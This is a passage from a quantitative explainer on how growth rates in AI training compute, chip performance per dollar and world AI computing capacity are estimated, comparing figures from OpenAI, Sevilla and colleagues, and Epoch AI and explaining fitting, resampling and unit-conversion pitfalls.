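| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 23.49 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 25.32 | 2.80 |
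| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 26.70 | 5.11 |

Three points rarely lie exactly on a line, so researchers use the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Its slope is

r = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is a model's release date in years, y is the logarithm of its training compute, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models. Here the two sums are 8.24 and 13.11, so r is 0.63 OOMs a year. That is about 4.25× a year, or a doubling time of 5.7 months.

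The line is within 0.05 OOMs, or about 12%, of all three models, but this looks impressive only because the example uses three convenient models. Replacing Grok 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 after a run of about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, lowers the slope to 0.44 OOMs a year, or 2.8×. Both were leading models of 2025, and the formula doesn't determine which one to include.

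Even within one company's models, the measured growth rate depends on which models are included. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT model used to be roughly two orders of magnitude larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, but it reversed the trend. A line fitted to the GPT series would be steep if it ended before GPT-5 and much less steep if it included GPT-5.

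Researchers state a rule for choosing which models to include. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough information available to estimate that compute. Sevilla and colleagues collected "milestone" models, which had to advance the state of the art and meet a test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. They chose models from 2020 onward subjectively because those models had had little time to collect citations.

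A list of milestone models still mixes projects of very different sizes. In one week of July 2025, Epoch AI's list gained both Grok 4 and EXAONE 4.0, an LG model that used about 185 times less compute. For the 428 notable models since 2010 in Epoch AI's analysis, the fitted line accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of training compute (R² = 0.60). The rest is variation between models of about the same age. To follow only the largest runs, a researcher must also select by size, for example by taking the ten largest models at any given time.

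### Resampling for an interval

A slope fitted to a few dozen models depends on which companies published their results. Researchers usually estimate this uncertainty with a resampling method called the bootstrap. With 19 models, they draw 19 at random from the list, allowing repeats, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. They then fit a line to the new list. After doing this 1,000 times, they discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the slopes, and the range of the remaining slopes is the 95% interval.

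Sevilla and colleagues also allowed for errors in the compute estimates by multiplying each model's compute by a random number between ½ and 2 in every round. They chose this range because two methods of estimating the same model's compute had differed by about a factor of 2. That is 0.30 OOMs, which is small compared with the differences between models.

Intervals from different analyses are not directly comparable. Sevilla and colleagues report 95% intervals, Epoch AI mostly reports 90% intervals, and Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth into components gives the 10th and 90th percentiles, an 80% interval. For the same data, if the estimated slopes follow a bell curve, an 80% interval is about two-thirds as wide as a 95% interval.

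Resampling also doesn't correct errors that many models share. If every estimate were twice the true value, the line would be 0.30 OOMs too high but its slope would be unchanged. The slope would be wrong if the errors changed over time, which is a real possibility because recent estimates often rest on little information. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range of nearly one OOM, based on comments from Anthropic that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. In its database, Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" if within 10 and "speculative" if within 30.

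Errors in the compute estimates for the newest and oldest models change the slope the most. In the example with three models, if the estimate for Grok 4 were three times too high, correcting it would reduce the slope from 0.63 to 0.54 OOMs a year, or from 4.25× to about 3.5× a year. The same correction to GPT-4, which is near the middle of the period, would change the slope by less than 0.01 OOMs a year.

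### Why doubling times have lopsided intervals

The tables in Sevilla and colleagues also show how an interval's shape changes with the unit. For 19 large-scale models from 2016 to 2022, which used exceptionally high compute for their time, the slope is 0.3 OOMs a year, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.5. The doubling time is 10.7 months, with an interval from 7.9 to 25.6 months. The printed interval for the slope is symmetric around the estimate, but the one for the doubling time extends less than three months below the estimate and almost 15 months above it.

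Rounding accounts for some of the interval's symmetry. Converting the three doubling times back gives a slope of 0.34 with an interval from 0.14 to 0.46, which extends 0.20 below the slope but only 0.12 above it. A 2024 Epoch AI estimate for notable models, fitted only to data since February 2022, shows the effect more clearly because its interval is almost symmetric in OOMs.

| Unit | Large-scale models, 2016–2022 (95% interval) | Notable models, 2022–2024 (90% interval) |
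|---|---|---|
| OOMs per year | 0.34 (0.14 to 0.46) | 0.64 (0.18 to 1.07) |
| Annual multiple | 2.2× (1.4× to 2.9×) | 4.4× (1.5× to 11.8×) |
| Doubling time (months) | 10.7 (7.9 to 25.6) | 5.6 (3.4 to 20.5) |

The slope of a fitted line is a weighted sum of the logarithms, so random error is about as likely to raise it as to lower it. The doubling time in months is 3.61 divided by the slope, so when the slope is small, a small error in it changes the doubling time a lot. Suppose the slope is 0.3 OOMs a year, give or take 0.2. The doubling time is then 12 months, but it could be as short as 7 or as long as 36. If the lower end of the slope's range were 0.01, the upper end of the doubling time would be 30 years. A slope of zero gives an infinite doubling time, and a negative slope gives a negative one, which is the halving time with a minus sign.

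This happened in another table in the same paper. For 13 game-playing systems from 2009 to 2022, the slope is 0.8 OOMs a year (interval 0.0 to 1.1) and the doubling time is 4.5 months (interval −4.1 to 35.5). Some of the resampled lists evidently had a slightly falling trend. Trends of 0.01 and −0.01 OOMs a year are both practically flat, but their doubling times are 361 and −361 months. Sorting by doubling time puts them at opposite ends of the list, so cutting off both ends removes the flat trends. The resulting interval includes a doubling time of one month, which would be growth of 3.6 OOMs a year, but excludes a doubling time of five years, which the slope interval allows.

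The remedy is to find the interval for the slope first and then convert its ends to doubling times. For the games, the resulting interval runs from doubling every 3.3 months to not doubling at all. This is a better argument for using OOMs per year than most of those in the debate at Epoch AI, although Christiano's doublings per year would work equally well. It also explains why Sevilla's footnote mentions estimates that ranged from days to years.

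### From 3.4 months to more than two years

OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published on 16 May 2018, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000×. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled almost immediately after OpenAI's report. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary of his result, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Their own 2022 paper reported a doubling time longer than OpenAI's but shorter than Lyzhov's result implies.

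| Estimate | Period | Annual multiple | OOMs per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | under 1.4× | under 0.15 | over 24 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | Sept 2012–Feb 2022 | 4.3× | 0.63 | 5.7 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | Sept 2012–Dec 2017 | 9.5× | 0.98 | 3.7 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale | 2016–2022 | 2.2× | 0.34 | 10.7 |
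| Epoch AI, notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 0.61 | 5.9 |
| Epoch AI, top 10 at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 0.72 | 5.0 |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 |

(The unit conversions are calculated from the rate that each source gives. OpenAI's number also wobbled a little. AI Impacts, a research project that keeps a record of such claims, preserves an earlier wording of the post with a doubling time of 3.5 months, and the caption of the original chart put it at 3.43.)

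Sample size explains little of the disagreement. Sevilla and colleagues fit 31 models from OpenAI's period, about twice OpenAI's 15, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Their headline growth rate is lower because of the years after 2017.

Compute also grew quickly after 2017, doubling every 4.5 months across all models in the dataset from December 2017 to February 2022. The doubling time was 3.7 months in the first period and 5.7 months over both periods together. The combined figure is longer than either because the trend lines for the two periods do not meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, a twentieth as much. A few huge models at the end of the first period, including AlphaGo Zero, make its line steeper, while the second line starts among the ordinary models. A growth rate for a short period can easily be too high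 for this reason, even if it is calculated correctly.

Sevilla and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had mixed two groups of models. In their account, the training compute of most models doubled about every six months both before and after 2016, but in late 2015 a few companies with much larger budgets started a separate trend of large-scale models, which used roughly two to three OOMs more compute. A single line fitted to both groups over the period when the large-scale models were appearing is too steep. Comparing only the largest model of each year, as Lyzhov did, gives a slow rate after that period, because compute grew more slowly within the large-scale group.

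The researchers picked the large-scale models by eye, then found a numerical cutoff that reproduced their selection. A model counts as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. Lowering the cutoff to 0.54 lengthens the large-scale group's doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6, so the result depends little on the exact cutoff. But it assumes that the models form two separate groups, and the researchers say they are not confident of that. They also offer a simpler reading in which a single trend slowed somewhat after 2017.

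AlphaGo Zero strongly affects both OpenAI's result and Lyzhov's, and its compute depends on what is counted. OpenAI's increase of 300,000× from AlexNet puts it at about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's current list has 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 2.4 OOMs lower, presumably because it leaves out the simulated games of Go that generated the training data and used most of the compute. With Epoch AI's figure, growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero was 0.62 OOMs a year, or 4.2×, almost exactly the rate that Epoch AI later settled on for the whole field.

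The same list still gives some support to OpenAI's fast trend. It puts GNMT, Google's translation system of September 2016, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Growth from AlexNet to GNMT was 1.04 OOMs a year, or 11×, and it slowed to 0.46 OOMs a year, or 2.9×, from GNMT to GPT-3. The evidence is thin, however, because OpenAI's estimate of GNMT's compute included a multiplier of about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, to allow for the production system's larger data set.

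### Epoch AI's rates since 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates and recommended summarizing the trend as 4–5× a year, or 0.60 to 0.70 OOMs. The training compute of notable models had grown 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval from 3.7× to 4.6×. (A separate Epoch AI page on notable models since 2010 gives 4.4× in its summary and 4.7× in its table of results.)

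For this analysis, Epoch AI dropped the division into regular and large-scale models and defined a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. By that definition, the training compute of frontier models grew 5.3× a year, 0.11 OOMs a year faster than that of notable models as a whole. Over 14 years, this difference adds up to 1.5 OOMs, so the gap between the largest models and the typical notable model widened by a factor of more than 30.

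The frontier also showed signs of slowing. Epoch AI compared a straight line with a bent one, whose slope changes at a date estimated from the data. A bent line always fits at least as well because it has more adjustable parameters, so Epoch AI scored the fits with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. For frontier models, the bent line scored better in every resampled list. The bend fell around 2018, give or take a year or so, and growth after it was 4.2× a year, with an interval from 3.6× to 4.9×.

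The estimated slowdown at the frontier depends on whether two AlphaGo programs are included and whether the fitted line can jump at the break, and the data don't determine either choice. The 4.2× estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3×. If the fitted line is also allowed to jump, the recent rate is 4.8× without the two programs and 4.35× with them. The estimates for growth after 2018 therefore range from 0.52 to 0.68 OOMs a year. For notable models as a whole, neither a bend nor a jump fit the data clearly better than a straight line.

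Epoch AI suggested that developers used far less than the capacity of the available hardware until about 2018. Once they saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly on existing clusters. Training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to arrange. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation.

Language models caught up with the overall frontier in a similar way. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5× a year from June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer design that nearly all of them now use, to May 2024. Growth was this fast in large part because they started far behind. The ten largest language models reached the frontier around mid-2020, and growth in their training compute then slowed to about 5.0× a year (interval 3.1× to 7.3×).

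Extrapolating from GPT-3 gives a rough test of these rates. Starting from 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, the largest training run would reach about 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023 at 4× a year and 3 × 10^25 at 5× a year. GPT-4 came out that month at an estimated 2 × 10^25. The test is not entirely fair, since GPT-4 was among the models used to estimate the rates. Epoch AI also checked what a forecaster could have known in June 2020. By then, training compute had grown 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Those rates would have put the largest run of March 2023 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes the GPT-4 estimate but spans almost a full OOM after less than three years.

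Epoch AI's dashboard now gives a growth rate of 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, or 0.60 to 0.78 OOMs a year. This rate covers the five largest language models at any time rather than the ten largest models of all kinds. Because the period starts after the slowdowns at the frontier and among language models, the rate doesn't show that growth has recovered from them. The interval includes the 4.2× that Epoch AI found for the frontier after 2018, and a change in the list of models could easily account for the difference.

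Recent growth is harder to check. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still that of Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 5× a year, a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP should have followed by July 2026. Perhaps no company had released a model trained with that much compute, or perhaps none had disclosed enough for an outsider to estimate it. Growth would have slowed in the first case but could have continued in the second, and a trend fitted to known models cannot show which is true.

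### What the growth consists of

Epoch AI used the same kind of fit to break down compute growth into faster chips, more chips and longer training runs for the ten largest models at any time since 2018. It fitted a separate line to the logarithm of each component and resampled the models 500 times.

| Component | Annual multiple (80% interval) | OOMs per year (80% interval) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
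| Speed of each chip | 1.41× (1.36× to 1.48×) | 0.149 (0.134 to 0.170) | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50× to 1.91×) | 0.228 (0.176 to 0.281) | 41% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53× (1.37× to 1.71×) | 0.185 (0.137 to 0.233) | 33% |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | 0.562 | 100% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× (3.74× to 4.62×) | 0.620 (0.573 to 0.665) | |

The increase in the number of chips is probably the largest contributor to the growth in training compute, but its uncertainty interval overlaps with that of training run length, so the order of the two is uncertain. Its lead is wider among the five largest models, where it accounts for 48% of the growth. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4× to 1.6× a year, the largest change Epoch AI found when it varied the starting year.

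The gap of 0.058 OOMs between the last two rows comes from the missing component figures. If Epoch AI knew all three figures for every model, the slopes of the three figures would add up exactly to the slope of their product, because each slope is a sum of logarithms multiplied by fixed weights. When each slope comes from a different list of models with different dates, the slopes need not add up.

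Rising utilization isn't needed to explain the gap, because the models with complete data reach the directly measured rate without it. In principle, it could also account for most of the gap.

### If training runs stop getting longer

Chips can keep getting faster and companies can keep buying more of them, at least for a while, but training runs cannot keep getting longer because a company that trains for years ends up with a model built on old chips and methods. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* explains that a competitor that starts later can overtake it by using better hardware and algorithms.

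A short calculation gives the best length. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date and its developer starts training L years earlier. The run is then stuck with chips and methods that are L years old at the end. If these together improve by r OOMs a year, the useful compute in the run is proportional to

L × 10^(−rL)

A longer run raises the first factor and lowers the second, and the product is largest when L = 0.434/r. In a later update, Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35×. These are 0.477 and 0.130 OOMs a year, which add up to 0.607, so the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI reports this limit with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, which mostly reflects uncertainty about the pace of algorithmic progress.

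The same analysis covers 38 large language models released since 2020 and finds that the length of their training runs has grown by about 1.4× a year. At that pace, they will reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is based on a set of chips that is fixed when training starts. Epoch AI left growing budgets out of the calculation because it thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run.

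If run length stops growing and nothing makes up for it, training compute would grow by 0.377 OOMs a year, which is the 0.562 in the table minus the 0.185 from run length. That is 2.4× a year instead of 3.65×, with a doubling time of 9.6 months instead of 6.4. These figures are based on averages since 2018. For the years after 2027, the current 5× a year and the more recent 1.4× for run length are probably a better starting point. Without the growth in run length, compute would then grow by 0.55 OOMs a year, or 3.6×, and double every 6.5 months. After five years, the largest run would be 0.73 OOMs below the 5× trend, or about a fifth of the size it would otherwise have been.

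Developers could make up the difference with more chips. In the breakdown since 2018, the number of chips would have to grow 2.6× a year instead of 1.7×. Each run would use as many chip-hours as if runs had continued to lengthen, so at a fixed hourly price it would cost no more. But the developer would need all those chips at once, with the buildings and electricity to run them, or would have to spread the run across several data centers.

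A developer can also train a larger model by diverting chips it already has from research experiments and from serving customers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that, even if new clusters take longer and longer to build, the leading companies could use this method to keep training compute growing at 5× a year for another year or two. After that, the largest training run could not grow faster than the company's total stock of chips.

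## Chip performance per dollar

The amount of computation each dollar buys affects how large a training run a developer can afford. Epoch AI estimates that this amount has grown by 49% (0.17 OOMs) a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66% (0.13 to 0.22 OOMs).

The estimate describes the average dollar spent on AI chips, not the best chip on the market. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined rated performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them:

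performance per dollar = Σ(performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ(priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

where i runs over 24 kinds of chip. A chip therefore counts in proportion to what buyers spent on it. The last quarter of 2025 shows how this works. The unit here is the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at its 2025 price of $26,000.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Share of spending |
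|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 3% |
| All others | 2.42 | 9.00 | 15% |
| Average dollar | 2.32 | 60.12 | 100% |

The TPU v6e had two and a half times the average performance per dollar, but it accounted for only 3% of spending, so the average stayed close to the figure for Nvidia's GB300.

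The unit counts come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database compiled from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its 90% intervals span about a factor of two. Errors in the mix of chips would affect the formula's result, though an error that inflated every chip's sales by the same factor would cancel out.

### Number formats

Performance in this formula means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Computers store numbers as strings of bits (zeros and ones), and a number format sets how many bits each number gets. A 16-bit format can represent at most 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. Longer formats are more precise but take more storage and computation. AI developers have learned to use less precision, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), common formats have shrunk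 from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further.

Halving the bit width of the number format usually doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit formats and 2 × 10^15 in 8-bit formats. Comparing an old chip's 16-bit speed with a new chip's 8-bit speed would therefore show 0.30 OOMs of progress even if the chips were identical. Multiplying speed by bit width removes this effect, since both H100 ratings come to about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second. At a price of $26,000, the H100 provides 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar.

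The correction fails when a chip is unusually fast in one format. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, point out that Nvidia's B300 performs 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits and 14 × 10^15 at 4 bits, 3.1 times as many. Its bit-weighted performance is therefore 3.6 × 10^16 at 8 bits and 5.6 × 10^16 at 4 bits.

This matters because the GB300, which took more than half of all spending in late 2025, uses the same generation of chip. Epoch AI puts its performance at roughly 200 times that of Nvidia's P100 from 2016. The P100 is rated at about 3.0 × 10^14 bit-operations per second, so the GB300's rating must be about 6 × 10^16, which matches its 4-bit speed rather than its 8-bit speed. Refitting the trend line with the GB300's 8-bit rating lowers the estimated growth from 49% a year to about 40%. The fairer rate depends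 on how much of their work buyers can do in 4 bits.

### A flat stretch and a jump

The quarterly averages, calculated from Epoch AI's table of prices and spending, do not look much like steady growth. The third column shows the fitted exponential trend, and the last shows the share of spending that went to Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Fitted trend | Blackwell share of spending |
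|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0% |
| 2023 Q2 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0% |
| 2024 Q1 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 0% |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | 1.30 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 1.43 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 1.75 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 1.93 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 2.14 | 79% |

Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grew 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. At the earlier rate, doubling would take about 12 years. Chips bought in 2024 delivered on average 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more than those bought in 2024.

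Individual chips' performance per dollar barely improved after they went on sale. The GB200's rose from 1.72 to 1.76 over a year, and only because of inflation, since Epoch AI gives it a single price throughout. The average rose because buyers switched from the H100 to Blackwell. By the end of 2025 most spending had already shifted to Blackwell, and the average rose only 2% in the last quarter.

Export policy also affected the average. Nvidia sold a slower chip, the H20, to Chinese customers, and its performance per dollar, 0.32, was by far the lowest in the table. The H20 accounted for 11% of spending in the first quarter of 2025. The US government restricted its export that April, and by the last quarter it had disappeared from the figures. Without the H20, the first-quarter average would have been 1.75 instead of 1.60, so some of the later growth came from the H20 dropping out of the average.

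Epoch AI calculated the 90% interval by resampling the twelve quarters. The interval describes uncertainty about the slope of the line and does not cover this unevenness. The growth rates in the early and later periods both fall outside it. A forecaster who extends the 49% growth rate is assuming that new chip generations will keep arriving, and buyers will keep switching to them, about as often as they did in these three years.

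### Why the endpoints give a lower rate

Performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 in the last quarter of 2025. That is a factor of 2.5, or 0.398 OOMs, in 2.75 years. The average growth rate was therefore 0.145 OOMs a year, or 1.40×, which is below the 1.49× from the fit.

The fitted trend rises by a factor of 3.0 over the same period. It starts well below the first quarter's actual value (0.71 against 0.92) but ends only slightly below the last quarter's. The endpoint calculation leaves out the ten quarters in between, which make the fitted line steeper. Performance per dollar dipped after the first quarter, stayed low through 2023, and was close to its final level by the third quarter of 2025.

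The first quarter of 2023 is also a poor starting point. Buyers spent only $3.8 billion on the chips in the table that quarter, a sixteenth of what they spent in the last quarter. Almost a third of it went to the mixed group of other chips, which offered better value than Nvidia's. Starting one quarter later raises the endpoint rate from 1.40× to 1.48×. Both methods are legitimate. The endpoint rate measures the change between two dates, while the fitted rate depends less on the choice of dates.

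### Whose price, and in which dollars

The headline rate is in constant 2025 dollars. Epoch AI converts earlier spending to 2025 prices with the US consumer price index, so an H100 that cost $30,000 in early 2023 counts as about $32,500. This raises the prices of older chips and makes measured growth faster. In nominal dollars, the amounts buyers paid, growth is 45% a year instead of 49%. The difference is only 0.012 OOMs a year, but it compounds to a factor of 1.3 over a decade. Constant dollars are better for judging technical progress, while nominal dollars are better for working out what next year's budget will buy.

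Epoch AI also measures price differently for different companies. Nvidia sells its chips to outside customers, so Epoch AI uses the sale price, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centers, so Epoch AI estimates what they pay their manufacturing partners. This makes performance per dollar for the TPU v6e and Trainium2 look higher than it would at the price an outside buyer would pay.

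Pricing some chips at cost and others at their sale price affects the level of performance per dollar much more than its growth. Fitting a line to only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately, all at sale prices, gives growth of 48% a year. Chips priced at cost were already a substantial part of the mix in 2023, so they raise performance per dollar at both the start and the end of the trend.

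The best value on sale stayed almost flat for more than a year, while the performance that the average dollar bought more than doubled. The TPU v6e entered the data in the third quarter of 2024 at 5.68 and still had the highest figure at the end of 2025, at 5.88.

None of these prices includes servers, networking, buildings or electricity. If those expenses fall more slowly than the chips' cost per unit of computation, a data center's total cost per unit can also fall more slowly.

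### Rated speed and useful speed

Epoch AI takes performance from manufacturers' specification sheets, which give a theoretical maximum. Real speed also depends on software, the connections between chips, and memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory. Across Nvidia's data-center chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year, compared with 40.8% for 16-bit arithmetic. For work limited by memory bandwidth, performance per dollar has therefore grown by about 0.03 OOMs a year.

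Useful speed can also grow faster than rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6× in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6×. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips. If both measures cover the same chips, and so the same spending, performance per dollar grew by a factor nearly twice as large for agentic inference as the chips' ratings indicate.

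### Why older estimates were lower

In *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar grew by 0.122 OOMs a year, based on the 32-bit speeds of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs). Rahman (2024) gave a similar rate in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. In 2022, Epoch AI considered a doubling time below two years implausible, but its current estimate is 1.7 years.

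| Estimate | Chips and period | OOMs per year | Annual multiple | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 0.122 | 1.32× | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 0.146 | 1.40× | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best value in each month, 57 GPUs | 0.102 | 1.26× | 3.0 |
| Rahman | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 0.11 | 1.3× | 2.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | 0.118 | 1.31× | 2.5 |
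| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | 0.149 | 1.41× | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips by spending, 2023–2025 | 0.173 | 1.49× | 1.7 |

Most of the increase in reported growth rates since 2022 seems to come from differences in method. At 32-bit precision, Del Sozzo and colleagues find almost the same rate as Epoch AI did in 2022, although their data include four more years and the first Blackwell chips. If hardware progress had sped up sharply, their rate should be higher.

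The number format accounts for a good part of the gap. In 2017 Nvidia began adding tensor cores, circuits specialized for the matrix arithmetic that AI models use, and the first ones supported 16-bit numbers. Going from 32 to 16 bits raises Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate by 0.03 OOMs a year. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) warns that real performance in AI training may be higher than shown because it charts the 32-bit figures. Del Sozzo and colleagues also use nominal dollars, and adjusting for inflation would add roughly another 0.01, bringing their 16-bit rate to about 0.16, close to the new estimate's 0.173.

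Weighting by spending and starting in 2023 could explain the rest. Epoch AI still says that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, and that Blackwell continues this pattern. That is 0.12 OOMs a year, the same as in 2022. Most buyers can take more than a year to switch to a new chip after its release. A three-year window that contains one big switch will show fast growth even if new generations arrive at the old pace.

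The accounting is rough because these estimates cover different chips and prices. For example, Epoch AI's earlier series on leading hardware added server costs to GPU prices and adjusted for inflation with a price index for the data industry. But the new measure also shows no sign of acceleration over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which came out nine years earlier. That is 1.57 OOMs, or 0.17 a year, the same rate as in the last three years.

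### A check against training costs

Growth in training compute should equal growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar, as in Sevilla's first example. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5× a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49× annual growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2× a year, close to the 5× reported for training compute. In OOMs per year, 0.54 plus 0.17 gives 0.72 (the terms are rounded), compared with the reported 0.70.

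The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. With costs rising 3.5× a year, any annual growth in performance per dollar between 1.14× and 1.71× would give a total within the 4× to 6× interval for training compute. The rate from 2022, 1.32×, also fits, giving a total of 4.6×.

The trends also cover different periods. The compute trend starts in 2020 and the performance-per-dollar trend in 2023, while the dashboard gives no dates for the cost trend. Developers also train on chips they bought earlier. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. A training run in 2025 could therefore have used hardware bought at 2023 prices and performance.

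"Training cost" can mean the rental price of the chips or a share of their purchase price plus electricity, and either may include staff. The dashboard does not specify which definition it uses. Only a cost based on the purchase price of chips, in constant dollars, would match the 1.49×. If the costs are in nominal dollars, the matching rate is 1.45× and the product falls to 5.1×.

The units do not quite match either. Training compute is measured in operations, whatever their number format, while the performance measure multiplies operations by bits. A developer that moves its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can perform about twice as many operations for the same money, with no change in bit-operations per dollar.

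## The world's AI computing capacity

Spending on AI chips multiplied by their performance per dollar gives the computing capacity that buyers add. This is a flow, the total computing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter. The stock is the total computing power of all AI chips in existence. News reports tend to call both "AI computing capacity", although they usually grow at different rates.

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported in a *Data Insights* headline that global AI computing capacity was doubling every 7 months. In October, it reported that new capacity was doubling every 9 months. The figures differ, but not because growth slowed during 2026 or because the first measures total capacity and the second measures additions to it.

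### How a stock grows when sales grow steadily

Suppose an industry sells 1 unit of computing power in its first year and 2.5 times the previous year's amount in each year after that, and nobody throws a chip away.

| Year | Sold that year | Growth in sales | Stock at year's end | Growth in stock | Growth in stock (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | | |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5× | 3.5 | 3.5× | 0.54 |
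| 3 | 6.25 | 2.5× | 9.75 | 2.8× | 0.45 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 2.5× | 25.4 | 2.6× | 0.42 |

The growth rate of the stock falls every year while the growth rate of sales never changes. If sales grow by a factor g each year, the stock after n years is (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1), and over the next year it grows by a factor of

g + (g − 1)/(gⁿ − 1)

The second term is large when the industry is young and has little old stock. It shrinks toward zero as n increases, so the stock's growth rate approaches the growth rate of sales from above. A fall in the stock's growth rate from 3.5× to 2.6× is therefore not enough to conclude that chip sales are slowing.

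Growth in the stock can also obscure a real slowdown in sales. If sales in year 5 stayed at 15.6 units, the stock would still grow by 62%, and even if they fell by half, it would grow by 31%.

### What the two headlines measured

Both headlines measure the flow. According to the method note on the page behind the January headline, Epoch AI fitted a log-linear trend to the computing power sold in each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. The same page describes its subject as total available computing capacity, which sounds like the stock.

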